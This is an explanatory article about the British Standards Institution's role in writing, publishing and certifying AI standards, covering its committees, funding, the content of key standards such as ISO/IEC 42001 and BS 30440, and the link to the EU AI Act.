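# The British Standards Institution and AI: standards, certification and the AI Standards Hub

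## What is BSI, and how does it take part in writing AI standards?

The British Standards Institution (BSI) is the United Kingdom's national standards body. It runs the committees in which British experts write technical standards, and it represents the country in the international and European organizations that do the same work on a larger scale. BSI is also a business that sells certification, testing, training and advice. It had 74,502 clients in 184 countries in 2025, according to BSI's *Annual Report & Accounts 2025*. (Germany's Federal Office for Information Security goes by the same initials and also publishes documents on AI, but it is a separate body.)

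BSI matters for AI governance because laws and policies on AI mostly set broad goals, such as managing risk or keeping people in control, and leave the practical detail to standards. The UK government favours this arrangement. *Shaping tomorrow* (2026), the digital standards strategy from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), presents standards as a more flexible alternative to regulation, since they are voluntary, are not legislation and can adapt more easily as technology changes. The people who write the standards therefore decide questions that legislators left open, and for most people in Britain the way to take part in that work is through BSI.

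### From tramway steel to AI

In 1901 the engineer Sir John Wolfe-Barry formed the committee that became BSI. According to BSI's *Our history*, one of the committee's first standards covered steel sections for tramways. The organization received a Royal Charter in 1929 and took its present name in 1931. A Royal Charter is the instrument by which the Crown creates a company and defines its purposes. BSI describes its Charter as an "enabling document". It permits BSI both to act as the national standards body and to sell certification and consultancy, and it imposes few specific duties. In 1942 the government recognised BSI as the sole issuer of national standards.

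The step in BSI's history that matters most for AI came in 1979, when it published BS 5750, the UK's first standard for quality management. Unlike a standard for tramway steel, which describes a product, BS 5750 described how an organization should run itself. It led to the ISO 9000 series, which companies now use worldwide. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, applies the same idea to AI.

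BSI is the UK's national standards body under a series of memoranda with government, and no statute gives it that role, as BSI (2024) acknowledges. Hansard (1982) reproduces an early memorandum, a later version dates from 2002, and officials and BSI signed the current one on 16 September 2024. The current *Memorandum of Understanding* (UK Government and BSI, 2024) is not legally binding, and either side can end it with a year's notice. Under it, BSI is the only producer of British Standards and agrees to help produce any standard that the government needs for legislation or public purchasing. The government agrees to respect BSI's independence and to pay an annual grant for standards work that the market might not support.

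BSI's AI work developed alongside SC 42, the joint committee on AI that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created in 2017. BSI follows SC 42 through a national committee, ART/1. Two BSI managers, Jones and Tan (2023), list that committee's publications in *Formal AI Standardization*. The earliest is a big-data vocabulary from 2019.

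### Standards, certificates and prefixes

A standard is a document, agreed by consensus among interested parties, that sets out requirements, guidance or definitions. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that an organization or product meets a standard. Accreditation is an authority's formal finding that a certification body is competent and impartial. In the UK, that authority is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) between UKAS and the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) describes UKAS as the sole national accreditation body.

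In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, and "should" marks guidance that an organization may consider and, with good reason, set aside. An informative report contains neither and only describes a subject. An organization can be certified only against requirements, because an auditor must be able to find that it has failed to meet them. For example, if an organization "shall" keep a record of its AI risk assessments, an auditor can ask for the record and find it missing. A company can therefore be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which contains requirements for an AI management system (the policies, roles, processes and records by which an organization governs its AI), but not to ISO/IEC 23894, which offers guidance on AI risk management.

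The letters before a document's number show where it came from and how much standing it has. The examples below appear in BSI's publications and the catalogue of the AI Standards Hub, a UK initiative that tracks AI standards.

| Prefix | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BS | British Standard of UK origin | BS 30440, validation framework for AI in healthcare |
| BS ISO/IEC | International standard that BSI has adopted | BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025, AI system impact assessment |
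| BS EN | European standard that BSI has adopted; "BS EN ISO/IEC" means the text began internationally and Europe took it up | BS EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023, AI concepts and terminology |
| PD | Published Document: a report or specification without the status of a full British Standard | PD ISO/IEC TR 24368:2022, overview of ethical and societal concerns |
| PAS | Publicly Available Specification: a fast-track document, often with a sponsor | PAS 2080, carbon management in infrastructure |

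A PAS lacks the formal consensus behind a British Standard, and in the memorandum BSI accepts a duty to keep people from confusing the two. A standard's prefix can also change while its text stays the same. BSI withdrew BS ISO/IEC 23894:2023 in June 2024, but the same international text is in the catalogue as BS EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024. The withdrawal of BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 in March 2026 probably has the same explanation, since Jones and Tan's list of forthcoming work already included that standard's European adoption.

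### How one standard came about

BSI's *ART/1* page divides the development of a standard into six stages: proposal, drafting, public comment, comment resolution, approval and publication. ISO/IEC 42001 is an example of this process.

According to its parent committee for information technology (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management system standard at its Tokyo meeting in October 2019, approved a study of whether the world needed one in April 2020, and approved a project plan that October. Experts from the member countries then drafted the text in one of SC 42's working groups. Volunteers write standards, and BSI's staff convene those volunteers rather than writing standards themselves.

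Drafts go out to the national bodies for comment. In Britain, ART/1's members discuss a draft and agree on one set of UK comments, which BSI sends back to the international committee. The public can comment too; BSI put out around 2,300 drafts across all subjects in 2025. Under the memorandum, civil servants who sit on BSI committees also indicate whether the government is likely to find a draft British Standard acceptable for regulation or purchasing. They do this before the draft goes to public consultation and again at final approval.

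Once the international working group has dealt with the comments, the national bodies vote. BSI casts the UK's vote, which ART/1 decides. If the draft passes, ISO and IEC publish it and each country decides whether to adopt it. BSI adopts most international standards and all European ones. ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in December 2023, and BSI published the British version the same month.

The standard took a little over four years to go from advisory group to publication. SC 42 approved the project plan two years before ChatGPT's release, and the standard came out a year after it. The government and BSI concede in their memorandum that slow or outdated standards can hinder innovation, and the risk is especially high in AI because the technology changes so quickly. Management system standards are less affected than most, because they deal with how an organization makes decisions and hardly at all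 with particular models, whereas standards for testing a specific kind of system are more exposed to changes in the technology.

All these stages require consensus, which has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. ISO/IEC Guide 2, the shared vocabulary of standards bodies, defines it as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group concerned. The definition also requires an effort to take every party's view into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity".

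One company cannot block a standard merely by disliking it. A committee has to judge whether the objection is substantial and whether the objector speaks for an important interest, and both judgements are open to argument. The opposition must also be sustained, which takes time and travel over several years, so an organization that can afford to attend only one meeting in four will struggle to keep it up. Unresolved disputes within BSI's own committees go to the Standards Policy and Strategy Committee, which is responsible for settling disagreements over standards development and also directs the work of ART/1.

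### ART/1 and the committees it follows

ART/1 is the UK "mirror" committee for SC 42 and for the European AI committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which means it forms the UK position in both. It also oversees purely British AI standards. The international role came first, and BSI still describes its AI standards work as primarily international.

SC 42 had 37 participating countries and 22 observers in 2023. It covers AI standards in general and advises other ISO and IEC committees whose subjects now involve AI, from medical devices to road vehicles. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat, and Wael Diab chairs the committee until the end of 2027, according to ISO.

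JTC 21 belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, and has a more political brief. Its official scope, as given on *CEN/CLC/JTC 21 Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Germany's national standards body, DIN, is to write standards that "underpin primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values" and to consider whether to adopt SC 42's work. Its best-known task is to write standards that support the EU AI Act.

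In mid-2026 ART/1's page listed 110 items in progress, 45 published and 12 withdrawn. Fewer than 110 are being actively drafted. For instance, a December 2022 proposal to adopt an international standard on the robustness of neural networks was still at the proposal stage three and a half years later. Even so, the workload is heavy for a committee of volunteers.

Jones and Tan counted 118 experts on ART/1 in 2023. Taking the percentages on their chart in the order of its legend, the membership divided as follows:

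| Sector | Share |
|---|---|
| Academic and research institutions | 24% |
| Large enterprises | 18% |
| Individual experts | 16% |
| Small and medium-sized enterprises | 14% |
| Consultancy and professional services | 8% |
| Government | 6% |
| Non-profits | 4% |
| Trade associations and professional bodies | 4% |
| Other | 6% |

Businesses of all sizes and consultancies together made up 40% of the ART/1 committee, and non-profits had about five seats. These figures cover membership only, not who attended meetings or drafted text, and the committee's makeup may have changed since.

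British experts have held several posts in both committees. Adam Leon Smith, whom the Alan Turing Institute lists as deputy chair of the UK's AI standards committee, leads two JTC 21 projects, one on AI system logging and the other on EN 18286, the standard for the quality management system that the AI Act requires of companies providing high-risk AI. In November 2024 Smith and another British expert, Stuart Reid, also convened SC 42's joint group on testing AI systems. Milan Patel and Peter Brown edited earlier SC 42 standards on machine learning systems and on the governance of AI. The UK also led work on ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the bodies that certify AI management systems.

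Such posts bring influence over a standard's structure and wording, though an editor still has to write what the committee will accept. They do not put Britain in charge of SC 42, whose five main working groups had convenors from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China in November 2024.

### Europe after Brexit

BSI remained in CEN and CENELEC after the UK left the EU. Both are associations of national standards bodies, with 34 members each, and membership has never depended on belonging to the EU. The UK had to accept the "single standard model", which means that BSI may not put forward a competing British standard where a voluntary European one supports EU rules, as BSI (2018) reported from the government's Brexit white paper. The 2024 memorandum confirms BSI's membership of both bodies, in line with their rules.

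As a result, British experts help write standards for the EU's AI Act, a law the UK Parliament did not pass, and BSI then publishes the finished texts as British Standards. This is useful for UK companies that sell in the EU, because one document serves both markets, but companies that sell only in Britain get a standard shaped around EU legislation.

### Who pays, and who gets to read

BSI has no shareholders. Its *Governance* page calls it a "non-profit distributing company", meaning that it may make a profit but reinvests it in the business. Revenue in 2025 was £748.9m. The division that develops and sells standards earned £85.6m of this, a little over a tenth. Management system certification, supplier audits and training earned £313.9m, the division that tests and certifies products, medical devices and AI earned £287.4m, and consulting earned £62.0m. Most revenue therefore comes from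 certification, testing and related services, but BSI's Charter gives priority to standards, allowing BSI to sell assessment and certification only in ways that do not prejudice its standards work.

BSI retained its 2025 after-tax profit of £43.0m. Under the memorandum, formal standards-making has priority for investment funding, and commercial profits normally cover any losses the national standards body makes. A "ring fence" separates the government's grant from the commercial business and forbids managers to favour that business at the expense of standards work. This safeguard is relevant to the conflict of interest in selling certificates.

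People have long complained that BSI charges for most of its standards, including many that public policy relies on. When a government points companies to a standard as the way to meet its expectations, the standard starts to work like a rule, and people should be able to read the rules they live under without paying. AI makes the problem more pressing. If a bank's AI system turned someone down for a loan and the bank answered their complaint by citing its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the customer would have to buy the standard to learn what the bank had undertaken to do.

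BSI replies that income from selling standards, together with training and certification, funds its work as the national standards body. Its Charter also lists selling standards among its purposes. The accounts partly support the funding argument. The standards division's revenue is larger than the whole group's pre-tax profit of £61.9m, so BSI could not give its standards away and carry on as before without other funding.

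It remains unsettled who should pay for standards. In the memorandum, the government and BSI agree that standards have some of the characteristics of "public goods", which is the usual argument for funding something through taxes. BSI already provides free standards in a narrow set of cases. Courts, coroners' inquests, police investigations and commissions of inquiry get them free, mostly after something has gone wrong. BSI also gives away a few standards for social reasons, such as BS 30417 on protective equipment that fits women and others whom manufacturers had overlooked. In AI, SC 42 agreed in 2023 to support a request to make the basic vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, freely available. This would help readers with the terms, but the requirements are in other documents. Making the few AI standards that policy relies on free would cost far less than making the whole catalogue free, though BSI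 would need ISO and IEC to agree for international texts.

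## What do the AI standards that BSI publishes ask for?

Most of BSI's AI documents help people describe, measure or manage AI systems, and few contain requirements that an AI product could fail to meet. The main exception is BS 30440, on AI in healthcare, which a panel of experts wrote so that an auditor could check a product against it. The table groups the main documents by purpose.

| Job | Document | Kind | Edition |
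|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on terms | ISO/IEC 22989, concepts and terminology | Definitions | BS EN, 2023 |
| Agree on terms | ISO/IEC 23053, machine learning systems | Description | ISO/IEC, 2022 |
| Manage risk | ISO/IEC 23894, AI risk management | Guidance | BS EN, 2024 |
| Manage risk | BS/AAMI 34971, machine learning in medical devices | Guidance | 2023 |
| Manage data | ISO/IEC 5259 series, data quality | Mixed; Part 3 has requirements | BS EN, 2025 (Parts 1 and 4) |
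| Find weaknesses | ISO/IEC TR 24027, bias | Report | 2021 text, adopted in Europe in 2023 |
| Find weaknesses | ISO/IEC TR 24028, trustworthiness | Report | 2020 |
| Find weaknesses | ISO/IEC 24029, robustness of neural networks | Part 1 report, Part 2 method | 2021 and 2023 |
| Consider ethics | BS 8611, robots | Guidance | 2023 |
| Consider ethics | PAS 440, responsible innovation | Guidance | 2020 |
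| Consider ethics | BS 9347, facial recognition | Code of practice | 2024 |
| State operating conditions | PAS 1883, automated vehicles | Specification | 2020 (first edition) |
| Validate a product | BS 30440, AI in healthcare | Specification | 2023 |

Some of these texts, like ISO/IEC 23894, have moved from a British edition to a European one. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) is the European edition of the bias report, and BSI then withdrew the British edition in February 2024. BSI also withdrew its 2024 edition of ISO/IEC 5259-1 in June 2025, and the AI Standards Hub now lists a 2025 European edition. A purchasing contract that cites a standard by its year can therefore be out of date within months.

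### Shared terms

ISO/IEC 22989 supplies the vocabulary for the other documents. The original British edition, BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), covers terms for data, machine learning, neural networks, trustworthiness, language processing and computer vision. It also distinguishes the parties involved in an AI system. If a bank buys a model to assess loan applications, the company that developed the model is an "AI producer", the bank is an "AI customer" and the applicant is an "AI subject". The standard divides a system's life into stages from inception to retirement, including design, verification and validation, deployment and monitoring.

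A shared vocabulary helps prevent misunderstandings over words such as "validation". Machine learning engineers use validation data to tune a model or choose between candidates, while auditors use "validation" to mean confirming that a system suits its intended use. A hospital and a software company could sign a contract requiring "validation" and each expect something different.

ISO/IEC 23053 describes the parts of a machine learning system (the task, the model, the data and the software tools) and the steps developers take to build and run one. Amendments to both documents cover generative AI. Neither document gives an organization much to do beyond learning the terms and using them consistently.

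### Managing risk and data

ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, to AI. An organization sets out its goals and what could go wrong, judges how likely and serious each risk is, decides what to do about it, and keeps monitoring it. The AI standard adds risks that a general method might miss, such as a model making decisions that nobody can explain. The organization decides for itself how much risk to accept.

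BS/AAMI 34971 is a guide to applying ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, to machine learning. BSI developed it with the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, an American standards body. A manufacturer that already checks for electrical faults and software errors would also check for risks such as unrepresentative training data or doctors trusting the device too much.

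The 5259 series deals with data quality. Part 1 defines the terms, Part 2 covers measures of quality, Part 3 sets requirements and guidelines for managing it, and Part 4 describes a process for doing so. BSI published a sixth part, on visualising data quality, in May 2026. If 800 of a developer's 10,000 X-ray records lack the patient's age, a completeness measure would give 92% for that field. The developer must still decide whether 92% is enough for the intended use. Missing ages matter more, for example, if the tool is for children's scans.

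### Measuring bias

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021) traces unwanted bias to people's thinking, data and engineering choices. In one of its examples, a model trained on a dataset of 60% men and 40% women can exaggerate the imbalance to 80% and 20% if its thresholds don't account for the original skew. The report also recommends talking directly to the groups a system will affect, and cautions that a single member of a group, perhaps someone on the design team, cannot always represent the range of views within it.

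The report then defines several fairness metrics. The simplest is demographic parity, which requires a model to make a given decision at the same rate for every group:

P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = m) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = n)

Here Ŷ is the model's decision, ŷ is a particular outcome such as approval, A is the person's group, and m and n are any two groups. If a lender's model approves 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 45 of 100 in another, the approval rates are 0.60 and 0.45, a gap of 15 percentage points.

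ISO/IEC's clause on metrics sets no pass mark for that gap. It lets the user choose the permitted difference, called "delta", preferably before testing. This model would pass a lender's own test if the lender chose a delta of 20 points, but fail if it chose 10.

The user also chooses the metric, which can matter even more. Equality of opportunity compares approval rates only among people who deserve approval, in this case those who would repay. Suppose 60 people in the first group and 45 in the second would repay, and the model approves exactly those people. It approves 100% of good borrowers in both groups, so the gap is zero. Now suppose 60 people in each group would repay, and the model approves all of them in the first group but only 45 in the second. The approval rates for good borrowers are then 100% and 75%, a gap of 25 points, even though the lender approved the same number of people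 as before. The lender may struggle to tell which case it is in, because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid.

ISO/IEC acknowledges that equal approval rates, which demographic parity requires, do not guarantee equally good predictions for each group. A model can also look fair when a tester compares sexes and races separately, yet treat people of a particular sex and race unfairly. Customers therefore learn very little from a company's claim to have followed TR 24027 unless the company names the groups it compared, the metric it used and the delta it allowed.

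### Trustworthiness and robustness

TR 24028 surveys what can make an AI system untrustworthy, including attacks, and ways to reduce those problems. Like the bias report, it contains no requirements.

ISO/IEC 24029 covers one of those problems, the robustness of neural networks, in more depth. A neural network is robust if it keeps working properly when its inputs change. Part 1 is an overview of ways to assess this. Part 2, which the AI Standards Hub lists in a 2023 British edition, covers formal methods, meaning mathematical proof. For a given X-ray, a formal proof can establish that no change in brightness up to a stated limit will alter a model's answer. If testers instead brightened a thousand X-rays slightly and checked the model's answers, they would learn only about those images and the changes they tried. The proof does not cover changes beyond the limit, so someone has to choose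 a limit that matches conditions in a real hospital.

### Robots, cameras and cars

BSI's purely British documents cover more specific uses of AI. BS 8611 helps designers look for ethical hazards in robots much as engineers look for physical ones. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) describes the 2016 edition, which grouped hazards into categories including physical, psychological, social and environmental ones and set out a process for reducing them. One psychological hazard of a companion robot for an older person might be that the person comes to believe the robot cares about them. The designer would record the hazard, judge how serious it is and change the design if necessary. BSI revised the guide in 2023.

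PAS 440 is a guide to responsible innovation in general, not specifically in AI. Responsible innovation means considering a new technology's likely effects on people and the environment while there is still time to change it.

BS 9347 covers facial recognition in video surveillance. BSI says it applies to the whole supply chain and starts with an assessment of whether an organization needs the technology, then moves on to buying, installing and using it. This order is sensible because an organization that has already bought the cameras has a strong reason to conclude that it needs them. According to Biometric Update's *BSI offers code of practice for ethical facial recognition use*, the code is based on six principles, including human oversight, privacy and technical robustness, and was priced at £244, or £122 for BSI members.

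It is hard to tell how many organizations follow these guides, because there are no certificates to count.

PAS 1883 has had a more visible influence, as a 2023 international standard, ISO 34503, built on its classification of driving conditions. PAS 1883 gives manufacturers a common way to describe an automated vehicle's "operational design domain", the conditions in which it is meant to drive itself, including the type of road, the weather and the surrounding traffic. A manufacturer might specify motorways in daylight without snow. PAS 1883 helps the manufacturer state those limits clearly, but it does not establish that the vehicle is safe within them.

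### BS 30440 and a hospital's X-ray tool

BS 30440 grew out of a review of existing guidance at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, according to BSI's *Champion safety and ethics*. BSI then convened a panel of clinicians, engineers, ethicists and others to turn that guidance into a specification. *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare*, by Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues (2023), several of whom helped develop the standard, describes 18 assessment criteria across five phases of a product's life, each with clauses that an auditor can check.

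Suppose a hospital wants to buy a tool that finds fractures on X-rays, and asks suppliers for a BS 30440 certificate.

In the inception phase, the supplier has to show that there is a healthcare need for the tool. In Future Care Capital's *‘A bit of a wild west’* (2022), an interview about the consultation draft, the panel's chair, Haider Husain, gave the example of a fracture tool, for which the evidence might be the number of fractures that tired doctors miss at night. A supplier that built a model before looking for a use would find such evidence harder to provide.

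The development phase concerns how the supplier built the product. The hospital would want to know where the training images came from and whether radiologists had a say in the design. Sujan and colleagues stress that the standard considers fairness both in the product and in who takes part in developing it. All five phases cover human factors, meaning how people work with the tool. The standard also has criteria on carbon impact, which drew overwhelmingly positive feedback in public consultation.

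For validation, the supplier must back up its clinical claims with research evidence. Husain gave the example of a supplier that had tested its product on 400 people, all of them white. The supplier could truthfully say that the product had worked in its tests, but a hospital in an ethnically mixed area would still not know whether it worked for its own patients. The draft therefore asked for information about the test subjects.

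The deployment phase is about whether the tool fits safely into the hospital's work. An accurate fracture tool can still cause harm if its alerts arrive after the patient has gone home, or if nobody has decided what happens when a doctor disagrees with its result.

Someone has to keep measuring the tool's accuracy once it is in use. If the hospital replaces its X-ray machines, the new images may differ from those the model was trained on, and the model's accuracy may fall without anyone noticing.

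Sujan and colleagues advise the supplier to start with a self-assessment, find the gaps and collect evidence while building the product. An external auditor then judges that evidence. The hospital can rely on the auditor's work instead of repeating all of it, which is much of the appeal for a hospital with no AI specialists.

In the cases that BSI has publicised, however, the health service did the work itself. BSI's promotional article *How BS 30440 is powering safer smarter NHS innovation* describes how Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust used the standard to compare two fracture-detection tools. The trust tested both tools on past scans and in "shadow mode", in which a tool reads scans without affecting patients' care. The better tool missed about seven in every 100 fractures (a sensitivity of 93%) and raised a false alarm on about one in every 100 scans without a fracture (a specificity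 of 98.8%). In BSI's other example, NHS South East London worked with London's five regional health partnerships to develop a framework that uses the standard to organise AI projects from first idea to monitoring.

Both organizations used BS 30440 as a guide rather than as a basis for certification. No supplier seems to have announced a certified product since the standard came out in 2023. Husain had predicted that adoption would depend on buyers writing the standard into their purchasing rules, and without that demand a supplier has little reason to pay for an audit. A fracture tool must also satisfy medical device law, which partly overlaps with the standard. The standard may be more useful for products that device law does not cover, such as software that plans staffing or predicts demand for beds, because those might otherwise get no independent assessment.

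A South Korean paper, *Developing a Framework for Self-regulatory Governance in Healthcare AI Research*, compares the standard with its own six-stage framework and finds that the standard lacks provisions on data management. The paper cites the overview by Sujan and colleagues, which is much shorter than the standard, so the full text may cover more than the paper reports.

Sujan and colleagues themselves point to a bigger gap, which is that BS 30440 assumes the supplier knows how the model was designed or can find out. A company that builds a tool for writing clinical notes on top of another firm's large language model may not know and may have no way to find out. To comply, it would have to build an "assurance wrapper" of its own safeguards and evidence around the model, and the standard does not explain how. This was a problem for the future when the panel was drafting the standard, but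 it now affects a large class of healthcare products.

### Language models and frontier AI

Other documents also fit general-purpose models poorly. The fairness metrics in TR 24027 suit systems that sort people into categories, such as "approve" and "refuse". A chatbot that gives one customer worse advice than another produces no approval rate to compare. BSI's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), also known as ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, contains requirements and guidance for testing any kind of AI according to its risks, but is not specific to language models.

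SC 42 is trying to fill this gap with ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, a specification for assessing generative AI systems that take text prompts and produce text. Singapore proposed it, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. The proposal, BSI's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, argues that test results are hard to compare because testers use inconsistent methods.

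The specification is to cover two main approaches. In benchmarking, testers give a model a fixed set of tasks and score its answers against criteria they chose beforehand. In red teaming, people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour and adjust their tactics as they learn what works. Benchmarking makes it easier to compare models, while red teaming is better at finding problems the testers didn't anticipate. The proposal treats the two as complementary and calls for an account of the limits of each.

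The specification covers attacks made through prompts but not data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. It will not set figures such as a minimum number of prompts. The committee's reason is that a minimum suitable for a shop's chatbot would be far too low for a system that gives medical advice. But a developer that tried 50 prompts and one that tried 50,000 could both argue that they had followed it. The specification also focuses on text, but an AI agent that operates software and spends money can do harm through its actions even when everything it writes looks harmless.

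The work is at an early stage. The project began on 12 September 2025, according to DIN's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, and SC 42 discussed it at its April 2026 meeting in Singapore. In mid-2026, ISO's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI* still listed it as an approved work item with a draft prepared by a working group. The project also relies on ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating language processing systems, which was unfinished when the project was proposed.

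In July 2026, ISO/IEC published *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2026), a report that contains no requirements. BSI's work list gave June 2026 as the start of drafting for TS 25568, which will offer guidance on the risks of generative AI. Another project deals with the quality of generative AI output. Meanwhile, BSI's commercial side launched assurance schemes in October, including one on the performance of large language models, according to Singal's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (2026).

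None of these projects is specifically about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A frontier developer can already use ISO/IEC 42001 to organise its management and ISO/IEC 23894 to think through its risks, and TS 42119-8 should eventually help it test more consistently. It would still have to find elsewhere, or decide for itself, what test result should stop it from releasing a model.

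## What does BSI check when it certifies or tests AI, and what does a pass prove?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from BSI shows that an organization has a working system for managing its AI, but not that the AI is accurate, fair or safe, because the auditors check how people make and record decisions, not the AI itself. BSI sells tests of AI models separately. It also assesses medical devices that contain AI and is preparing to assess other products under the EU AI Act.

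### ISO/IEC 42001 at a recruitment software firm

Suppose a firm sells a tool that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. A large employer wants to see an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before it buys, so the firm seeks one. BSI confirms that the current British edition of the standard, from 2026, has the same requirements as the 2023 edition.

The firm first sets the scope of its management system, which might include the screening tool but not the chatbot that answers its customers' questions. The certificate states the scope, so the employer should check that it covers the tool. Senior managers then approve an AI policy and decide who is responsible for what, including who can stop a release.

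Next, the firm assesses its risks. For example, a model that learned from an employer's past hires, most of them men, might rank women lower. The firm judges how likely and serious this is by criteria it has set itself, then decides what to do about it.

The standard also requires an impact assessment, which considers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. A fault that wrongly rejects one good applicant in 200 may hardly affect the firm's business, but it could deprive each of those applicants of a job. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on when to carry out an impact assessment, whom to consider and what to record, but the firm can use a different method and still pass.

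The firm then chooses its controls, the measures for managing these risks. Annex A of the standard lists 38, on subjects such as data, the AI system's life cycle and third parties, according to the BSI webinar *AI Governance and Assurance* (Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati, 2026). The firm lists the controls it needs in a "statement of applicability" and explains why it included or excluded each one. A firm that builds everything itself might leave out a control on suppliers, but a recruitment firm would struggle to justify leaving out one on data quality.

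The firm must also audit itself. Suppose its internal auditor finds that engineers released two of the last ten versions without the bias test the firm's procedure requires. The firm has to deal with those two releases, find out why the test was missed and check that its fix works.

### How BSI audits the firm

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, divides the first audit into two stages. In stage one, BSI's auditors read the firm's documents and judge whether it is ready. In stage two, they interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow those documents. For example, they might pick three releases and ask for each one's bias test results and the name of its approver. The firm must correct any serious failure before BSI will certify it, and someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision.

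The certificate lasts three years. Auditors check part of the system in a surveillance visit at least once a year and carry out a fuller audit before renewal. Between visits, the firm may release dozens of versions of its tool that no auditor has examined.

The auditors look for evidence that the firm tests for bias, but they do not feed applications into the tool and measure the bias themselves. Like the ISO/IEC report on bias, ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the firm to set its own limit on bias. An auditor could ask how the firm chose that limit and whether it had considered discrimination law, but the standard sets no figure for the tool to meet.

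The employer can still learn from the certificate that somebody at the firm is responsible for bias, that the firm keeps test results, and that it has a procedure for when things go wrong. The employer can learn more by asking to see the statement of applicability and the latest test results.

Some of BSI's clients claim more than this. Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati quote a manager at Tonic Easy Medical, who said that certification means doctors can trust its system's guidance to be "reliable, accurate, and transparent". The chief executive of Umony said certification lets the company tell banks "it's safe to let this system review your data". Both claims are about products, which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not test.

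BSI's other certified clients include KPMG Australia, Axis Bank, the camera maker i-PRO and Miro, which makes online whiteboards. The total number of certified clients is harder to find. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page refers to more than 100 organizations "working with BSI to gain" certification, which may include many that are still preparing. In a BSI survey of business leaders, 26% said their organization was taking steps to align with the standard, but an organization can do that without an audit.

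### Who checks the auditors?

Companies can sell AI audits without accreditation, and BSI (2025) warned of a possible "wild west" of unchecked providers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is meant to improve these audits. It adds to the general rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1 by specifying the expertise a certification body's staff need for each role in an AI audit. An auditor experienced in factory quality systems would therefore need to learn about AI before auditing the recruitment firm. According to BSI, certification bodies must now comply with ISO/IEC 42006 to get accreditation for this work.

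BSI announced on 17 November 2025 that it had become the first body UKAS had accredited to certify organizations to ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS assessed BSI's technical capability and management system during and after a pilot. BSI also held accreditation from the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), the Dutch equivalent of UKAS. The US ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredited BSI on 10 March 2026, and BSI (2026) described this as the first "triple accreditation" from the three bodies.

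The standard had been out for almost two years when UKAS accredited BSI. When a certification body issued a certificate before its first accreditation, customers had to rely on the body's own procedures and reputation, and perhaps on its accreditation for other standards, such as information security. The audit may have been just as thorough, but no accreditation authority had confirmed that the body was competent to audit AI management. A customer who sees an early certificate can ask whether the body has since reissued it under accreditation.

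### EN 18286 and the EU AI Act

The AI Act treats recruitment tools as high-risk, and Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system. The firm's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would help but would not be enough. The table draws on *EN 18286*, a BSI webinar from 21 July (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), which compares ISO/IEC 42001 with the European standard written for Article 17.

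| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| What an auditor assesses | The organization and how it governs AI | How the provider keeps each of a defined set of AI systems in line with the Act |
| Main users | Organizations that develop or use AI | Providers of high-risk AI |
| Design and testing | Requirements for processes, with a choice of controls | Requirements for each AI system |
| Strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing | Required |
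| Monitoring after sale | The organization's performance | Each system in use |
| Reporting serious incidents to authorities | Nothing | Required |

ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on telling users about incidents, which is different from reporting them to a regulator. If a software error made the screening tool reject every applicant over 50 for a week, the firm would record the problem under ISO/IEC 42001, fix it and probably tell the employers affected. EN 18286 would also require a procedure for deciding whether this was a serious incident and reporting it to the authorities.

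Naderi and colleagues find that the two standards overlap heavily on leadership, planning, staff and internal audits, so a certified firm has already done much of the management work and mostly still needs evidence about each product. They are more doubtful that EN 18286 suits companies whose AI is not high-risk. By their count, such a company could apply about 47% of the clauses as written and another 37% with some reinterpretation, but the other 16% would have little meaning.

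Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that in May 2024 the EU's AI Office saw gaps between the international standard and the AI Act. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 can give a provider a "presumption of conformity", which means that if the provider follows the standard, the authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirements. The presumption starts only after the European Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

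On 23 July 2026, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) prematurely described the new standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". BSI had noted in its own webinar slides two days earlier that the Official Journal did not yet cite the standard. In *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), CEN-CENELEC said it expected the citation later in the year. The Official Journal cited the standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

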